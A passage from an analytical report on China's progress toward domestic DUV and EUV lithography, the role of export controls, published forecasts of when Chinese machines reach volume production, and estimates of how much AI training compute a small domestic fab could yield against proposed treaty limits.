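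The Information's sources said that most of the machine's parts were domestic but some critical ones came from Japan, and that delays at local suppliers had held back production. The Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses presumably came from older ASML machines or resellers. If Aishengna also depends on salvaged lenses, it could use up the supply quickly, and each machine it builds would replace an old ASML machine rather than add to China's total.

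### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

The EUV project is more secretive. According to a December 2025 Reuters report, which Jacobs describes in detail in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. It fills almost an entire factory floor. The builders made it much larger than ASML's 180-ton machine to get more light. Reuters' sources said the prototype was working and generating EUV light but had not made any working chips.

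The project recruited former ASML engineers under aliases and gave them identity cards with false names. One of them recognised former colleagues who were also using assumed names. China has recruited chip specialists abroad since 2019, offering signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan (up to about $700,000). The recruits included Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology. About 100 young engineers take apart and reassemble components of EUV and DUV machines while cameras record their desks, and they earn bonuses for reproducing a part. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) cites a source who told Reuters that the project would have been nearly impossible without the people from ASML.

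Many of the parts are foreign too. The engineers salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought used equipment on the secondary market, some of it at public auctions in China. The prototype also contains Nikon and Canon parts that are subject to export restrictions. It shows that people who know how an EUV machine works can assemble much of one from parts that foreign governments meant to keep from them, but it doesn't prove that China can make those parts itself.

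It's unclear whether the Shenzhen machine is a complete prototype or a light source with some optics attached. Reuters' sources described a whole lithography system and said that the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, a state laboratory, had integrated EUV light into the optical system in early 2025. In its overview of Chinese toolmakers, Tom's Hardware calls the same machine a prototype light source that hasn't yet exposed a wafer. In its article on Huang, it doubts that China is close to assembling even a prototype scanner. Without a printed pattern, outsiders can't tell how well the optics and stages work.

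Beijing's official target for working chips from the prototype is 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Later news has added little about the machine itself. In October 2026, Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). As of early December, there was still no public report of a working chip.

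### Light sources and mirrors

Chinese EUV light sources are much dimmer than ASML's, so they would expose wafers more slowly. ASML's production machines use sources of roughly 600 W, while the best Chinese figure in Tom's Hardware's overview is about 100 W, from a group at Harbin Institute of Technology. That group uses a laser to help an electric discharge turn tin into plasma, which TrendForce says should wear the electrodes less than a discharge alone. Lin Nan's group instead fires a solid-state laser at the tin and converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light. A commercial source needs to convert roughly 5.5%.

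Two start-ups have also shown EUV light sources. Former members of a Tsinghua University laboratory founded Langdao Silex in 2024. The company exhibited a source at a fair in October 2026, claiming an output of over 15 W and 90% domestic components, but didn't switch it on. Tom's Hardware suspects in *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* that Langdao measured the power at the plasma, while ASML measures it after a mirror has collected the light, so the usable output is probably lower. Even if all 15 W were usable, that would be a fortieth of what ASML's sources deliver. In November, EUVIC Optics raised about $7 million to develop its source further. Its founder says the existing prototype is already good enough for inspecting chips and developing photoresists, according to iXBT.com's *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). Anyone who wants to make EUV chips will need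 both inspection and photoresists, but neither company's source is a lithography machine.

Low source power matters less to a government than to ASML's customers. With equally good mirrors, a 100 W source would expose wafers at about a sixth of the speed of a 600 W one, or about 37 wafers an hour compared with 220 for ASML's NXE:3800E. If a machine with the 100 W source ran half the time, it could print the 14 EUV layers of TSMC's 5 nm process on almost 1,000 wafers a month.

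Poor mirrors are harder to work around. If their shape is slightly wrong, the pattern on the wafer blurs or shifts, and more exposure time doesn't help. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* compares a suitable mirror to a planet Earth whose largest bump is the size of a toy car. Chinese suppliers reportedly can't make mirrors this smooth. Less reflective mirrors also waste light. If each mirror reflected 65% instead of the usual 70%, the share of light left after eleven reflections would fall from about 2% to 0.9%, so even less light from a weak source would reach the wafer.

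Zeiss takes months to make and align these mirrors. The Changchun institute leads China's attempt to replace them, and one of Reuters' sources said it was still several steps behind Zeiss in accuracy and consistency. The team can salvage mirrors from old equipment for one prototype, but very few used EUV machines exist, and none should be in China.

### Other machines and materials

Chinese companies have done much better with the other machines in a fab. The table gives their share of the Chinese market where a figure exists, or the foreign companies' share where it doesn't. The 2025 shares for etching, deposition, inspection and lithography come from China's semiconductor industry association, via Tom's Hardware's overview. The photoresist share comes from Tom's Hardware's article on Aishengna, and the design software share is a common estimate from 2025.

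| Input | Domestic share | What Chinese suppliers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Etching | Over 40% | AMEC's tools work in advanced processes |
| Deposition | Over 40% | Naura is now among the world's five largest toolmakers |
| Inspection and measurement | 25% | Well behind KLA of the United States |
| Lithography | 18% | Mostly machines for older chips and packaging |
| Coating and developing | No figure; Tokyo Electron has about 90% worldwide | Kingsemi has reached 28 nm and is aiming for 14 nm |
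| Lasers for DUV machines | No figure; three foreign firms have over 80% worldwide | RSLaser has a prototype for 90 nm and 65 nm machines |
| Photoresist for immersion DUV | Under 1% | Xuzhou B&C says its products cover 45 nm to 28 nm |
| Masks | No reliable figure | SMIC makes its own, with imported writing machines |
| Design software | Under 30% | Empyrean covers parts of the design process |

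China is strongest in etching and deposition, the steps that multipatterning uses most. China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) says AMEC's sales have grown by more than 35% a year on average since 2012. China is weaker in inspection. This could slow an independent fab more than inspection's small share of the equipment budget suggests, because yields would take longer to rise if engineers couldn't find and remove defects.

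According to the association, 35% of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025 was domestic, up from about 10% three years earlier. Bernstein's estimate for 2026 is only 28%, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*, so the two figures presumably cover different things. Both include fabs for older chips, where the demands on Chinese tools are lower. Since the end of 2025, Beijing has required at least half of the equipment in new capacity to be domestic, which will raise the share even if the tools don't improve. Despite the reported growth, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and Empyrean called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" in March 2026.

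Photoresist can take years to get from qualification to volume production. Nata Opto-electronic built a production line for 193 nm resists and passed a customer's qualification in December 2020, but had sold little by the time the project formally finished in 2024. The resist also has to suit the coating machine, which has to work in step with the scanner. A fab that received one of Aishengna's machines would still need a coating machine, a laser and a resist, and the best of each are foreign.

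Market shares are less informative for masks and design software. Large chipmakers make many of their own masks, which never reach the market. Software differs from a machine because a company can keep using a copy it already has, with or without a licence, but this becomes difficult when the fab changes its process and the software needs updating to match.

### Whether export controls delayed the effort or caused it

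Critics of export controls argue that the controls forced China to build machines it would otherwise have bought. The clearest example is YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, which got about half its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022. It is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). YMTC had no obvious reason to give up tools that worked, so the controls very probably caused the change.

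The timing of the lithography projects also suggests that export controls pushed China to build its own tools. The recruitment of foreign chip specialists began in 2019, the year the Dutch government blocked China's first EUV machine. Yuliangsheng and Aishengna date from 2022 and 2023, when the controls on chipmaking equipment became much tighter. According to CSIS, China's third state chip fund prioritised equipment after the United States escalated its controls. Huawei had little reason to organise a lithography industry while TSMC was making its chips. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* reports that ASML's finance chief said the MATCH Act would push China to build its own tools. ASML would lose sales under the bill, which gives him a reason to argue against it.

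Supporters of controls can answer that China wanted its own machines long before anyone refused to sell to it. SMEE was already 17 years old in 2019. CSIS points out that a national science and technology plan had named lithography a strategic technology before the American controls began, and AMEC's sales had already been growing quickly for most of a decade. On this view, China would have tried to replace ASML even without the controls, and could also have bought and studied ASML's best machines.

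The prototypes are the best evidence that export controls delayed China. Reuters' sources said the Shenzhen machine trails ASML's largely because the team couldn't get optics like those from Zeiss. heise online argues that even a complete ASML machine is of little use without ASML's engineers to install and maintain it. If China could have bought EUV machines with full service since 2019, SMIC would probably have made 5 nm chips in quantity by now, and engineers who wanted to copy the machines would have had working examples.

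The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The controls clearly delayed China's most advanced chips, because SMIC had to develop its processes without EUV. Their effect on Chinese lithography machines is less certain, since they brought in money and willing customers but also made foreign parts and example machines harder to get. SMEE's record suggests that the customers mattered. In the 17 years before 2019, when fabs could freely buy ASML's immersion machines, SMEE got no further than a dry machine for 90 nm chips, while Yuliangsheng had an immersion machine on trial at SMIC within about three years of its founding. The comparison is imperfect because Yuliangsheng could build on earlier Chinese work and reportedly used German lenses. It still seems likely that the controls brought a Chinese immersion machine closer, but they may well have delayed a Chinese EUV machine, because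 far fewer EUV parts were available to salvage.

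## What past lithography projects and forecasts say about timing

Only ASML has ever turned EUV lithography into a product, so anyone forecasting when China will do it has to rely heavily on how long ASML took. The first large industrial programme began in 1997 and aimed to have a machine ready for fabs by 2004. The first products containing EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, so the work took about three times as long as planned.

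### How ASML became the only maker of EUV machines

Researchers in Japan and the United States began working on EUV lithography in the 1980s. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) describes how Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented an early result in 1986 to an audience that seemed not to believe him. In 1997 the US Department of Energy stopped funding its laboratories' EUV programme. Intel and several partners then formed a consortium, EUV LLC, and committed $250 million to keep the laboratories working. At the time, an industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates to succeed DUV. ASML joined the consortium in 1999.

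| Year | Milestone | Years since 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | ASML ships demonstration machines to research centres in Belgium and New York | 9 |
| 2008 | The New York centre makes the first EUV test chips | 11 |
| 2010 | Samsung receives ASML's first pre-production machine | 13 |
| 2013 | ASML ships its first production machine | 16 |
| 2019 | Samsung and TSMC ship the first products made with EUV | 22 |
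| 2020 | TSMC starts 5 nm production | 23 |

The consortium built a prototype before it closed in 2004, but the light sources were still too weak, the masks had defects, and the mirrors did not last. In 2005 a conference speaker predicted that "no one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV". As the dates slipped, the price rose from the $15 million to $20 million per machine that ASML and Nikon were quoting in 2001 to $120 million for ASML's pre-production model by 2010. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) puts ASML's spending on EUV research at more than €6 billion over 17 years.

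ASML could not develop EUV lithography alone. In 2012, when ASML was short of cash, Intel committed $4 billion and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each in return for shares. ASML then bought Cymer, which made the light source, because the source was the last major problem.

Canon and Nikon led the world in lithography sales in the mid-1990s, but both first pursued alternatives to EUV as the successor to DUV. Canon worked on X-ray lithography until 2001, and Nikon tried until 2005 to commercialise a machine that projected electrons through a mask. The US government also prevented EUV LLC from licensing its technology to Japanese toolmakers, which the consortium's former head later blamed for the lack of competition in EUV. Canon gave up on EUV by 2009. Nikon announced deliveries of two EUV machines in 2007 but gave up in 2011 because the cost had grown too high. Neither company had solved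 the problems that ASML worked on for another eight years, so we can't assume that more money would have been enough.

### The forecast of June 2026

The most detailed public forecast comes from AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting non-profit, and The Substrate, a publication separate from the X-ray start-up Substrate. The forecast estimates when Chinese immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips and Chinese EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips will each reach large-scale commercial use.

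The industry-level method takes the time the world's chip industry needed to bring a technology to commercial maturity and adds it to the year China started. Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research in 1988, and TSMC began making 7 nm chips with immersion DUV in 2018. Adding those 30 years to 2002, when SMEE was founded, gives an estimate of 2032 for China to reach the same point.

The product-level method matches China's best machine to an older ASML machine of similar capability, then adds the time it took to get from that ASML machine to a given production milestone. If the 2025 Shenzhen EUV prototype is about as good as ASML's 2008 demonstration machines, China would match TSMC's 2020 5 nm production 12 years after the prototype, in 2037. The table shows the calculation behind every date.

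| Milestone | Method | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm | Industry-level | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2011 + 27 = 2038 |
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm | Product-level | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm | Industry-level | 2015 + 23 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 |
| EUV for 5 nm | Product-level | 2025 + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

The later starting points are also judgement calls. SMEE sold its first DUV machine, an early dry type, in 2011, 20 years after ASML did. China made EUV a national goal in 2015, but Huawei's involvement and several new toolmakers date from around 2021.

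Together, the methods give dates of 2032 to 2038 for immersion DUV and 2037 to 2044 for EUV. These ranges reflect only different choices of start and end dates, so they are not confidence intervals. AI Futures Project treats them as a starting point to adjust, and thinks any forecast that places either event in the 2020s needs a strong justification.

### How much one company's history can tell us

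The agreement between the two methods is weak support for either, because both measure the same companies' progress to the same end dates.

The industry-level figure for immersion DUV looks especially unreliable. Chipmakers spent most of those 30 years working through older nodes and had no use for a machine good enough for 7 nm, so engineers did not need all that time to build one. A follower can aim at 7 nm from the start. SMEE has also been slower than the industry. In 2012, 24 years after Nikon's first DUV machine, TSMC was already making 28 nm chips with immersion machines, while SMEE, now 24 years old, sells only dry ones.

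The product-level method at least starts from what China has now, but it depends on matching China's machine to the right ASML model. AI Futures Project compares Yuliangsheng's immersion machine to ASML's models of 2007. Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS think China is where ASML was in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. Counting from 2004 instead, and adding the resulting number of years to 2026, moves the date for 7 nm from 2033–2036 to 2037–2040. The date also depends on which Chinese company is compared with ASML. Tom's Hardware's *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools* reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that SMEE is 20 years behind ASML.

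Three companies tried to sell EUV machines and only ASML succeeded, so a forecast based on its history alone will tend to be too early. Such a forecast could also be too late, because ASML was not always in a hurry and China has a more pressing reason to finish. VerWey notes that chipmakers found ways to keep using DUV machines, which made EUV less urgent, and that many companies cut research budgets after the dot-com crash of 2001.

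### Advantages and handicaps of a follower

A follower knows which approach worked. China can skip xenon, which ASML tried as the source of its EUV plasma before it switched to droplets of tin. AI Futures Project also says that China has hacked ASML and related institutions several times. Hiring may help more than stealing documents. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed seven industry experts about what China's toolmakers lacked. The experts rated people with technical know-how about as important as investment, blueprints and access to foreign machines combined.

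China probably also has enough money. The third phase of its state chip fund has $48 billion and explicitly targets lithography. The fund pays for much else, but ASML reportedly spent only a fraction of that amount on EUV research.

AI could shorten the work further, though AI Futures Project is highly uncertain by how much. An EUV machine needs millions of lines of code, which AI agents can already help write. Better simulations could replace some experiments, and automated laboratories could run others faster.

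How much time AI would save depends on how much of the work is physical. Suppose AI tripled the speed of design, software and analysis but did not speed up polishing mirrors, assembling machines or running wafers. If physical work accounts for half of the 12 years in the product-level estimate, the total falls to eight years and the estimated date moves from 2037 to 2033. If it accounts for four-fifths, AI saves less than two years. The physical share is probably large. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that Zeiss takes a year to produce the optics for one of the newest EUV machines, and a wafer spends months in the fab before engineers can test the finished chips.

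China's main handicap is its suppliers. Zeiss and Trumpf already led the world in optics and lasers before they worked on EUV, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university research. One weak component can delay the whole machine. Export controls on etching, deposition and inspection tools also make it harder to set up a production line good enough to test a new scanner.

ASML's customers contributed engineering expertise as well as money. TSMC's head of EUV described the two companies as "one team", and TSMC's engineers could usually tell whether a fault came from the scanner or from another step. SMIC has less experience of diagnosing faults this way, and its low yields leave it with fewer good wafers to compare. Chinese fabs have also avoided domestic scanners in the past. A toolmaking executive told Nikkei Asia about an SMEE machine that still didn't work properly after a year in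 a customer's fab. But that reluctance is fading. SMIC and CXMT have accepted significant yield losses to try Chinese tools, and an engineer at Naura said that chipmakers share the settings and data from their foreign machines with Chinese toolmakers.

For immersion DUV, the advantages seem likely to outweigh the handicaps, because China has hundreds of ASML's machines to study and its fabs now need a replacement for them. The balance is less clear for EUV, because knowing that ASML uses mirrors doesn't help much with polishing them.

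### What the July 2026 machines change

The July 2026 reports of series production of machines in Shanghai do not contradict AI Futures Project's forecast. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) pointed out that the forecast was barely a month old when the reports came out. But the forecast concerns large-scale production of 7 nm chips, which comes much later than the first deliveries of machines, and AI Futures Project already knew that Yuliangsheng hoped to start mass production as early as 2027.

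Tom's Hardware expects a chipmaker to spend about a year running a first Chinese immersion machine on test wafers, comparing it with ASML's and reporting its faults. The chipmaker could then order more machines, but it would need roughly another year to qualify them for a single layer, and more time for other layers. A machine that arrived in late 2026 would therefore start regular production in late 2028 at the earliest, probably on an undemanding layer.

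The deliveries justify a small revision. If the machines match ASML's NXT:1950i, as AI Futures Project expected of the model Yuliangsheng planned for 2027, China reached that stage in 2026. The forecast dates the NXT:1950i to 2009, six years before ASML's first machine capable of 7 nm and nine years before TSMC's 7 nm production. Adding those gaps to 2026 gives a product-level range of 2032 to 2035, one year earlier than before. To refute the forecast, SMIC would have to print the tightest layers of its 7 nm chips on Chinese machines, in volume, before 2032.

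### Other forecasts and the events they date

Much of the apparent gap between this forecast and others, which can be as large as a decade, comes from differences in what is being predicted. CSET's survey was about when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry. China could supply all its own fabs without ever having one. UBS thinks Chinese machines are unlikely to be used abroad, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *瑞银：中国未来十年料难赶上ASML顶尖光刻技术*.

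In late 2024 RAND, an American think tank, asked a crowd of forecasters two questions that were more precise because they set minimum speeds and excluded machines built only for research or demonstration. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) contains the immersion question. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *China's Lithography Leap* explains that RAND planned to compare the crowd with its own analysts.

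RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026) compares crowd forecasting with the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's. The experts were slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the paper. Only the deadline for immersion machines had passed by then, so this is weak evidence that experts do better.

The Metaculus question *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023) is about a much easier event than selling products made with such a machine. ASML was quoting prices for EUV machines 18 years before its customers sold anything made with them. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted "pre-commercial" EUV machines, a term that AI Futures Project says could describe ASML's machines from 2006 to 2019.

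UBS forecasts when the machines will be produced in volume, not when chips will be. Its analysts relied on patents, especially for lasers and light sources. Patents could understate the progress of a secret project like the one in Shenzhen, but they could also overstate progress, because companies patent things they can't yet build.

| Event in China | Forecast | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
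| First working chip from the EUV prototype | Official target; people close to the project, via TrendForce | 2028; 2030 |
| A company markets an EUV machine | Metaculus users, September 2025 | 80% before 2033 |
| Fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines | Patel, March 2026 | By 2030 |
| Immersion machine for volume production, at least 140 wafers an hour | RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024 | 37% before 2026 |
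| EUV machine for volume production, at least 90 wafers an hour | RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024 | 45% before 2030 |
| Volume production of immersion machines | UBS, September 2026 | 2028 to 2031 |
| An EUV machine that could replace ASML's | UBS, September 2026 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| Large-scale 7 nm production with Chinese immersion machines | AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 2032 to 2038 |
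| Large-scale 5 nm production with Chinese EUV machines | AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 2037 to 2044 |

Several of these forecasts are compatible. ASML's first EUV test chips came 12 years before TSMC's 5 nm production. If the Shenzhen machine made a working chip between 2028 and 2030 and China then moved at the same pace, it would reach 5 nm production between 2040 and 2042.

RAND's crowd disagrees with AI Futures Project about EUV. The crowd gave a 45% chance of success before 2030, but AI Futures Project's earliest date is 2034 even after we move it three years earlier to match RAND's event. We use three years because ASML began shipping its first EUV machine for high-volume production in 2017, three years before 5 nm chips.

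The later dates seem more credible. ANI's *China's EUV Dream Faces Decade-Long Delay, Report Warns* (2026) reports that Ahn Jin-ho, the EUV specialist in Seoul, also considers high-volume EUV manufacturing in China unlikely within a decade, though he thinks a one-off demonstration is possible. Official Chinese targets have also been too optimistic. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists goals of producing immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030, and China missed the first by more than a year.

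TrendForce reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, thinks the ban on EUV sales would leave China's chip industry 10 to 15 years behind. This estimate is harder to convert into a date because he described a gap without naming a milestone. If it means reaching TSMC's 2020 position 10 to 15 years late, it implies 2030 to 2035.

### Machines too poor to sell

Most of these forecasts concern commercial production because investors and officials who set export controls want to know when China will compete with ASML and TSMC. A commercial milestone is also easier to check than a laboratory's claim to have made a few chips. But a treaty could be at risk years before that milestone, because a government that wants chips for its own use can run a scanner that is too slow and unreliable to sell.

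ASML's machines went through such a stage. In February 2015, TSMC reported that it had exposed 1,022 wafers in one day on a single EUV machine. At that rate, the machine could have printed the 14 EUV layers of a 5 nm process on about 2,200 wafers a month, five years before TSMC began 5 nm production. One day's output is weak evidence of reliability, and the masks, resists and the rest of the process were not ready. Still, a machine that averaged a third of that speed could have supplied a small fab.

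The product-level method puts commercial production in China between 2037 and 2039. By the same method, China would reach the equivalent of that 2015 test between 2032 and 2034 if it matched ASML's pace.

The gap is smaller for immersion DUV, where ASML's first machine capable of 7 nm came only three years before TSMC's volume production. But cruder machines might be enough to make a few advanced chips. AI Futures Project thinks the machine Yuliangsheng planned for 2027 could make chips below 28 nm, but with serious yield problems. China might therefore make small numbers of advanced chips on its own immersion machines before 2030, if their overlay is good enough. Didier Scemama, an analyst at Bank of America, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese lithography was highly unlikely to match ASML's but was good enough for China.

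All of these dates assume China's existing fabs, toolmakers, and stock of foreign machines to take apart. An actor without them would be closer to where the EUV consortium stood in 1997, though it would know that the technology works. At ASML's pace, such an actor starting now would reach commercial 5 nm production in 2049.

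## How much computing a small fab could add

A fab too small and wasteful to compete with TSMC could still make enough chips for a training run that a treaty forbids. Suppose an actor has a working 7 nm line that starts 1,000 wafers a month. China was starting just under 20,000 a month at 7 nm and 5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, so this line would be about a twentieth of that size. Nobody has published figures from such a fab, so the output figures here are calculations from stated assumptions.

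### From wafers to H100-equivalents

The example needs four assumptions:

- All 1,000 wafers get through the fab.
- Each wafer holds 82 dies of 650 mm². Dividing the wafer's area by the die's gives 108, but about a quarter of those would hang over the round edge.
- Either 14% or 52% of the dies work, the yields that the simple model gives for 0.3 and 0.1 defects per cm².
- Each working die does a third of the work of an H100.

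At the lower yield, the fab makes 1,000 × 82 × 0.14 × 1/3, or about 4,000 H100-equivalents a month. At the higher yield, it makes about 14,000.

The figure of a third is consistent with real 7 nm chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, or 30% per die. The chip's specifications suggest 40% per die. Nvidia's own 7 nm chip, the A100, also has about a third of the H100's rated speed, though its die is larger at 826 mm².

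The yield is less certain. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports CSIS estimates that about 20% of SMIC's 7 nm chips work fully and that about 75% of 910Cs survive packaging. With those figures, the example gives 4,100 H100-equivalents a month, almost the same as the low case.

A forecast for Huawei leads to a similar estimate. Tom's Hardware reports that SemiAnalysis expected up to 1.2 million Ascend 910B dies in the last quarter of 2025, and Patel and colleagues assumed that SMIC would give Ascend chips at most 20,000 wafers a month. Together, these figures imply 20 good dies per wafer, a yield of 24%, or more if SMIC used fewer wafers. The low case is therefore a reasonable estimate for a fab about as good as SMIC's. A newcomer could easily do worse, and the high case would need a process much closer to TSMC's.

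### What those chips could train

Treaty proposals usually measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) it takes. An H100 can do about 10^15 of these per second at 16-bit precision. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate uses 40% of that speed. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so one H100 does roughly 10^21 FLOP a month, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 1,000 H100s for a month.

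Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals to forbid training runs above a certain size, ranging from 10^24 FLOP in the strictest proposal to 10^27 in the loosest. The next table shows how long the fab's chips would need for runs of different sizes. Developers rarely publish how much computing their largest models took, so the figures for GPT-4 and for 2025 are outside estimates. The figure for 2026 is a guess that assumes the earlier growth of four to five times a year continues.

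| Training run | FLOP | Time on one month's chips | Time on one year's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| About three times GPT-3 (2020) | 10^24 | 2 to 7 days | Less than a day |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 1.4 to 5 months | 3 to 12 days |
| Largest runs of 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 3 to 10 years | 3 to 10 months |
| Frontier run in 2026 | 2 × 10^27 | 11 to 40 years | 11 to 40 months |

How dangerous the fab is therefore depends on where the treaty sets its limit. An actor could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP with the fab's first month of chips, but couldn't keep up with the leading companies, because a year's output would be 48,000 to 168,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of what Nvidia is making in 2026.

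The times in the last column are optimistic because they assume that all the chips can work together on one model. With each die providing a third of an H100's computing power, a year's output is 144,000 to 504,000 dies. Keeping that many busy on one task is difficult even for companies with the best networks and software.

### How many scanners the line needs

The number of scanners depends on how many exposures each wafer needs. Without EUV, a 7 nm chip takes up to 34 patterning steps where EUV would take nine, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. That count presumably leaves out the coarser layers, which don't need EUV. An article on SemiWiki, an industry website, puts the total number of masks in the 60s for processes with fin-shaped transistors. Some of those layers could be printed on a cheaper dry machine, so a range of 34 to 65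 immersion exposures per wafer should cover most cases. The example fab would then need 34,000 to 65,000 exposures a month.

One ASML machine can do much more than that. Martin van den Brink, then ASML's technology chief, reported in SPIE's *Lithography continues to drive Moore's law* that an NXT:1950i had processed 1.5 million wafers in a year. That record averages 125,000 a month, about three-quarters of what the machine would process running nonstop at its rated speed. ASML has since made its machines faster, partly because multipatterning needs so many exposures. *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes* (de Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues, 2016) describes design changes that raised the rated speed from 250 to 275 wafers an hour.

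The speed of the new Chinese immersion machine is not public, but the machine reportedly resembles the NXT:1950i, which Raaijmakers lists at 175 wafers an hour in its original form. Jones (2018), in *SEMICON West*, assumed that EUV machines still in development run 60% of the time. If the Chinese machine also runs 60% of the time, at half the NXT:1950i's speed, it would make about 38,000 exposures a month. A much worse machine, exposing 40 wafers an hour and running 40% of the time, would make about 12,000.

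| Machine | Exposures a month | Machines needed at 34 exposures per wafer | Machines needed at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML NXT:1980Di, 275 an hour, running 80% of the time | 161,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| ASML NXT:1950i in its record year | 125,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Slower machine, 88 an hour, running 60% of the time | 38,000 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Poor machine, 40 an hour, running 40% of the time | 12,000 | 2.9 | 5.6 |

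A line with only one scanner stops whenever the scanner breaks, so the builder would probably want two even if both were from ASML. A small line has an advantage in overlay, the alignment between layers. It can print all the critical layers of a wafer on the same scanner, so they share the same small lens distortions and line up better.

Aishengna planned five immersion machines for 2026, less than 4% of what ASML ships in a year, according to Tom's Hardware. They would make little difference to chipmakers elsewhere, but at 38,000 exposures a month each, they could supply 2,900 to 5,600 wafers a month. Even at the low yield, those wafers would contain 140,000 to 270,000 H100-equivalents a year. That is only about 1% of Nvidia's output, but it is enough to train GPT-4 in less than a week. If all five machines were as slow as the poor machine in the table, they could still supply 900 to 1,700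 wafers a month. These estimates assume that the machines are accurate enough for multipatterning, which nobody has shown.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to set an upper limit on its chip production. The limit would be valid but imprecise, because a single machine missing from the count would change it a lot. One ASML scanner that matched the record could supply 1,900 to 3,700 wafers a month, or roughly 8,000 to 15,000 H100-equivalents at the low yield.

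### What older nodes are worth

An actor that can't make 7 nm chips might settle for an older process. The 28 nm node is especially attractive because an immersion machine can print each layer in a single exposure, so poor overlay does less harm. Chips that companies sold or used at older nodes give an idea of what the actor would lose.

Nvidia's V100, from 2017, uses TSMC's 12 nm process, a refinement of the generation that SMIC calls 14 nm. It does 125 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, about an eighth of an H100's speed. Its die measures 815 mm², so only 63 fit on a wafer.

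Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which it began using in 2015, is a 28 nm chip with a die of no more than 331 mm². It does 92 trillion operations a second, but only on 8-bit whole numbers, because Google designed it to run finished models rather than train them. With 16-bit numbers it does a quarter as many, or 23 trillion, which is a generous estimate for a 28 nm training chip of the same size. Nvidia's Titan X, a 28 nm graphics chip also from 2015, gives a pessimistic estimate of about 6.6 trillion operations a second at 32-bit precision. Researchers did use it for training, but it has no special circuits for multiplying matrices.

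The next table assumes 0.1 defects per cm² for every chip. An actor is more likely to achieve this at the older nodes, where the process has fewer steps. The electricity column compares the chips' maximum power for the same amount of computing and uses the A100's power for the 7 nm die.

| Chip | Good dies per wafer | Chips to match one H100 | Electricity, H100 = 1 | H100-equivalents a month from 1,000 wafers |
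|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example die, 7 nm | 43 | 3 | 1.8 | 14,000 |
| Nvidia V100, 12 nm | 28 | 8 | 3.4 | 3,500 |
| Google's first TPU at 16 bits, 28 nm | 127 | 43 | 4.6 | 3,000 |
| Nvidia Titan X, 28 nm | 50 | 150 | 54 | 330 |

A well-run 12 nm line would produce almost as much computing as a 7 nm line with a yield of 14%. An actor with little experience might therefore do better with the 12 nm process, especially since it would need fewer exposures and could start sooner.

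Chips made at 12 nm can train large models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on V100s, which are 12 nm chips. The run used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and would have taken roughly 15 days on 10,000 chips. At the same speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take the same 10,000 chips about seven weeks. The 12 nm line in the table would make 28,000 V100s a month.

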